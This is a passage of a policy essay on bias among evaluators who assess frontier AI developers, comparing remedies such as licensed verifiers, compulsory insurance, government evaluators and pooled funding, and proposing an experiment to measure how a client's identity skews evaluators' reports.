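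Published criticism includes only the problems that evaluators noticed and chose to report. Suppose an assessment could reveal 20 problems. A team with no ties to the developer would find 16, but the embedded team finds 12 because it accepts an explanation favorable to the developer for the other four. It publishes all 12, so readers see a long, candid list. The evaluators have hidden nothing, but neither they nor their readers know that four problems are missing.

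A second team could help readers roughly estimate how many problems the first one missed. Suppose two teams work separately. One finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. If every problem is equally easy to find, and one team finding a problem doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, the best estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together the teams have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. But two teams that share the same friends, assumptions or fear of losing access will tend to miss the same problems, which makes the estimate too low. The second team should therefore have as few ties to the developer as possible.

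Developers could also plant faults before an assessment and see how many the evaluators find. This would directly measure misses, but only for the kinds of fault that someone at the developer thought to plant. Evaluators could learn to look for artificial faults and overlook real ones.

### Which remedy would remove which bias?

Developers have a reasonable case for arranging assessments themselves, but their reasons for sharing information with evaluators do not explain why they should also choose the evaluators or control what those evaluators may publish. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Giving trusted outsiders deep access lets someone other than the company examine that information now, without waiting for Congress to act. A developer also knows which systems are new and which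 questions need specialist skills.

Some proposals would have governments license private verifiers. The government would set safety outcomes, and independent verification organisations would compete to certify that developers meet them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. California's SB 813 bill would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this year. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

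LawAI objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier. The threat of losing a licence should discourage knowing misconduct if the regulator really withdraws licences. It would do less to prevent sincere bias, especially if the state's desired outcomes were vague. Competition could also make matters worse, because a developer choosing among verifiers that all meet the minimum standard has a strong incentive to hire the one most likely to give it the benefit of the doubt.

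LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. As in Joshua Ronen's proposal for company accounts, the evaluator's client would then be an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would eventually lose money on claims.

Insurers set car premiums using records of millions of accidents, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters. An insurer could collect premiums for ten years before learning that it had charged far too little. Its losses would also stop at the policy limit or at its own bankruptcy. If a policy covers $5 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $10 billion accident from a $1 trillion one. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the catastrophes METR studies.

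The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. If government evaluators had a legal right to enter, the developer could not revoke their access. They would still work beside the developer's staff every day, and some would hope for a job there at several times their government salary. A government may also want its own country's developers to succeed, so its evaluators could face political pressure in place of commercial pressure.

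A shared funding pool is the closest match to the Gujarat experiment, in which a central fund paid randomly assigned auditors and false reports fell sharply. Developers could pay into the pool in proportion to their size, and an independent body would assign the evaluators, so an evaluator's income would not depend on any one developer's approval. Anthropic has said that pooled funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. But plants in Gujarat had to admit the auditor they were assigned. Without a similar obligation, developers could still use access to reward evaluators, even though they no longer paid them directly.

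The table compares the four proposals by what each would do to the pressures on an evaluator.

| Proposal | Developer's choice and payment | Fear of losing access | Familiarity and job prospects | Ambiguous standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | Remain | Remains while the developer can change verifier | Remain | Shrink if the state sets precise standards |
| Insurers hire the evaluator | Mostly removed | Shrinks if insurance is compulsory | Remain | Remain, but the insurer has more reason to want accuracy |
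| Government evaluators | Removed | Removed if the law guarantees entry | Remain | Remain |
| Evaluators assigned and paid from a pool | Removed | Removed only if developers must admit them | Shrink if evaluators rotate | Remain |

Governments could combine some of these four options, for example by giving pool-funded evaluators a legal right of entry. None of the four removes ambiguity by itself, because that requires better science and clearer thresholds. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. When two teams can run the same test separately, each has less room to interpret the results in a developer's favour.

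Developers could also make two smaller changes without new laws. First, they could promise evaluators access for a fixed term, perhaps two years, that they cannot shorten because of an unwelcome finding. Moore and colleagues recommended similar fixed terms for auditors. This would weaken the threat of losing access during the term, though probably not near the end, when the evaluator starts to hope for renewal. Second, they could let a neutral referee with access to the secrets decide contested redactions. A developer could still protect a training method, but it would have to persuade the referee that a damaging fact was a trade secret.

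### How to test evaluators directly

The studies of auditors, lawyers and forensic experts make bias among AI evaluators plausible, but they cannot show how large it is. An experiment could measure it by giving evaluators the same evidence file and varying only who they are told hired them.

The file would describe an invented developer and contain test scores, interview notes, a staff survey and a draft risk report, much like the material METR examined at Anthropic. The experimenters would generate the data from a simulation with the true speed-up from AI set at, say, 1.8. They would also plant ten real flaws in the draft report, such as a survey question that invites a low answer, and ten features that look suspicious but are harmless.

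Participants would be randomly assigned to three groups. On the first page of the file, one group would read that the developer had engaged them, and another that a regulator had. The third group's file would not mention a client. This third group matters most because without it, nobody could tell which of the other two was biased. The 2010 experiment with auditors had no such group.

Participants would write a report for whoever had engaged them, then privately estimate the speed-up, with a substantial reward for accuracy. If the group working for the developer reported a speed-up of 1.4 but privately estimated 1.8, it would be knowingly softening its conclusions. If it gave 1.4 both times while the group with no client gave 1.8, the bias would look sincere. Some people may repeat their public figure just to seem consistent, so half of each group should give the private estimate first.

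The planted features would help show whether working for the developer makes evaluators more lenient or less accurate, which published criticism cannot do. Suppose participants with no client find six of the ten flaws and wrongly object to two of the harmless features. If those working for the developer find four flaws and object to no harmless features, they are more lenient in general. If they find four flaws but still object to two harmless features, they are less accurate. This distinction would help in choosing a remedy, since a reminder to be sceptical could correct leniency but might not improve accuracy.

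A further version could test whether the prospect of access biases evaluators as a fee does. All participants would work for a developer that paid them nothing. Half would learn that the developer would read their reports and invite some of them back for privileged access to an unreleased model, and the other half would learn that a lottery would decide who was invited. The offer would have to be real, because participants who doubted it would have no reason to fear losing access.

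Finding enough participants would be hard. The experiment would need about 115 people in each of its three groups, or 345 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the auditors' d of 0.37. Detecting an effect of 0.85, the largest among the forensic experts, would require only about 22 in each group. Few organisations employ 345 experienced evaluators, so the experimenters would probably have to include researchers from universities and related fields, or ask each participant to assess several files.

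Evaluators also tend to know this literature, so someone who read "the developer has engaged you" in an obvious experiment would guess its purpose and try to look independent. The forensic study avoided this by persuading experts that the case was real, but a similar deception might be difficult among a few hundred people who talk to each other, and the experimenters would lose some trust. It would be less deceptive to put the client's name in an ordinary covering letter, describe the study truthfully as one about how experts assess risk reports, and explain its full purpose afterwards.

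Spending one day with a file also cannot reproduce the effects of working among colleagues for three months or getting a job offer from the company. If governments or developers created a pool of evaluators, they could learn more by randomly assigning real evaluators to developers and having second teams repeat a random sample of the assessments. Some of the first teams would work inside the developer, and others would receive the same documents at their own offices. Comparing their findings with those of the second teams would show whether working inside helped evaluators find problems or made them more willing to explain problems away.
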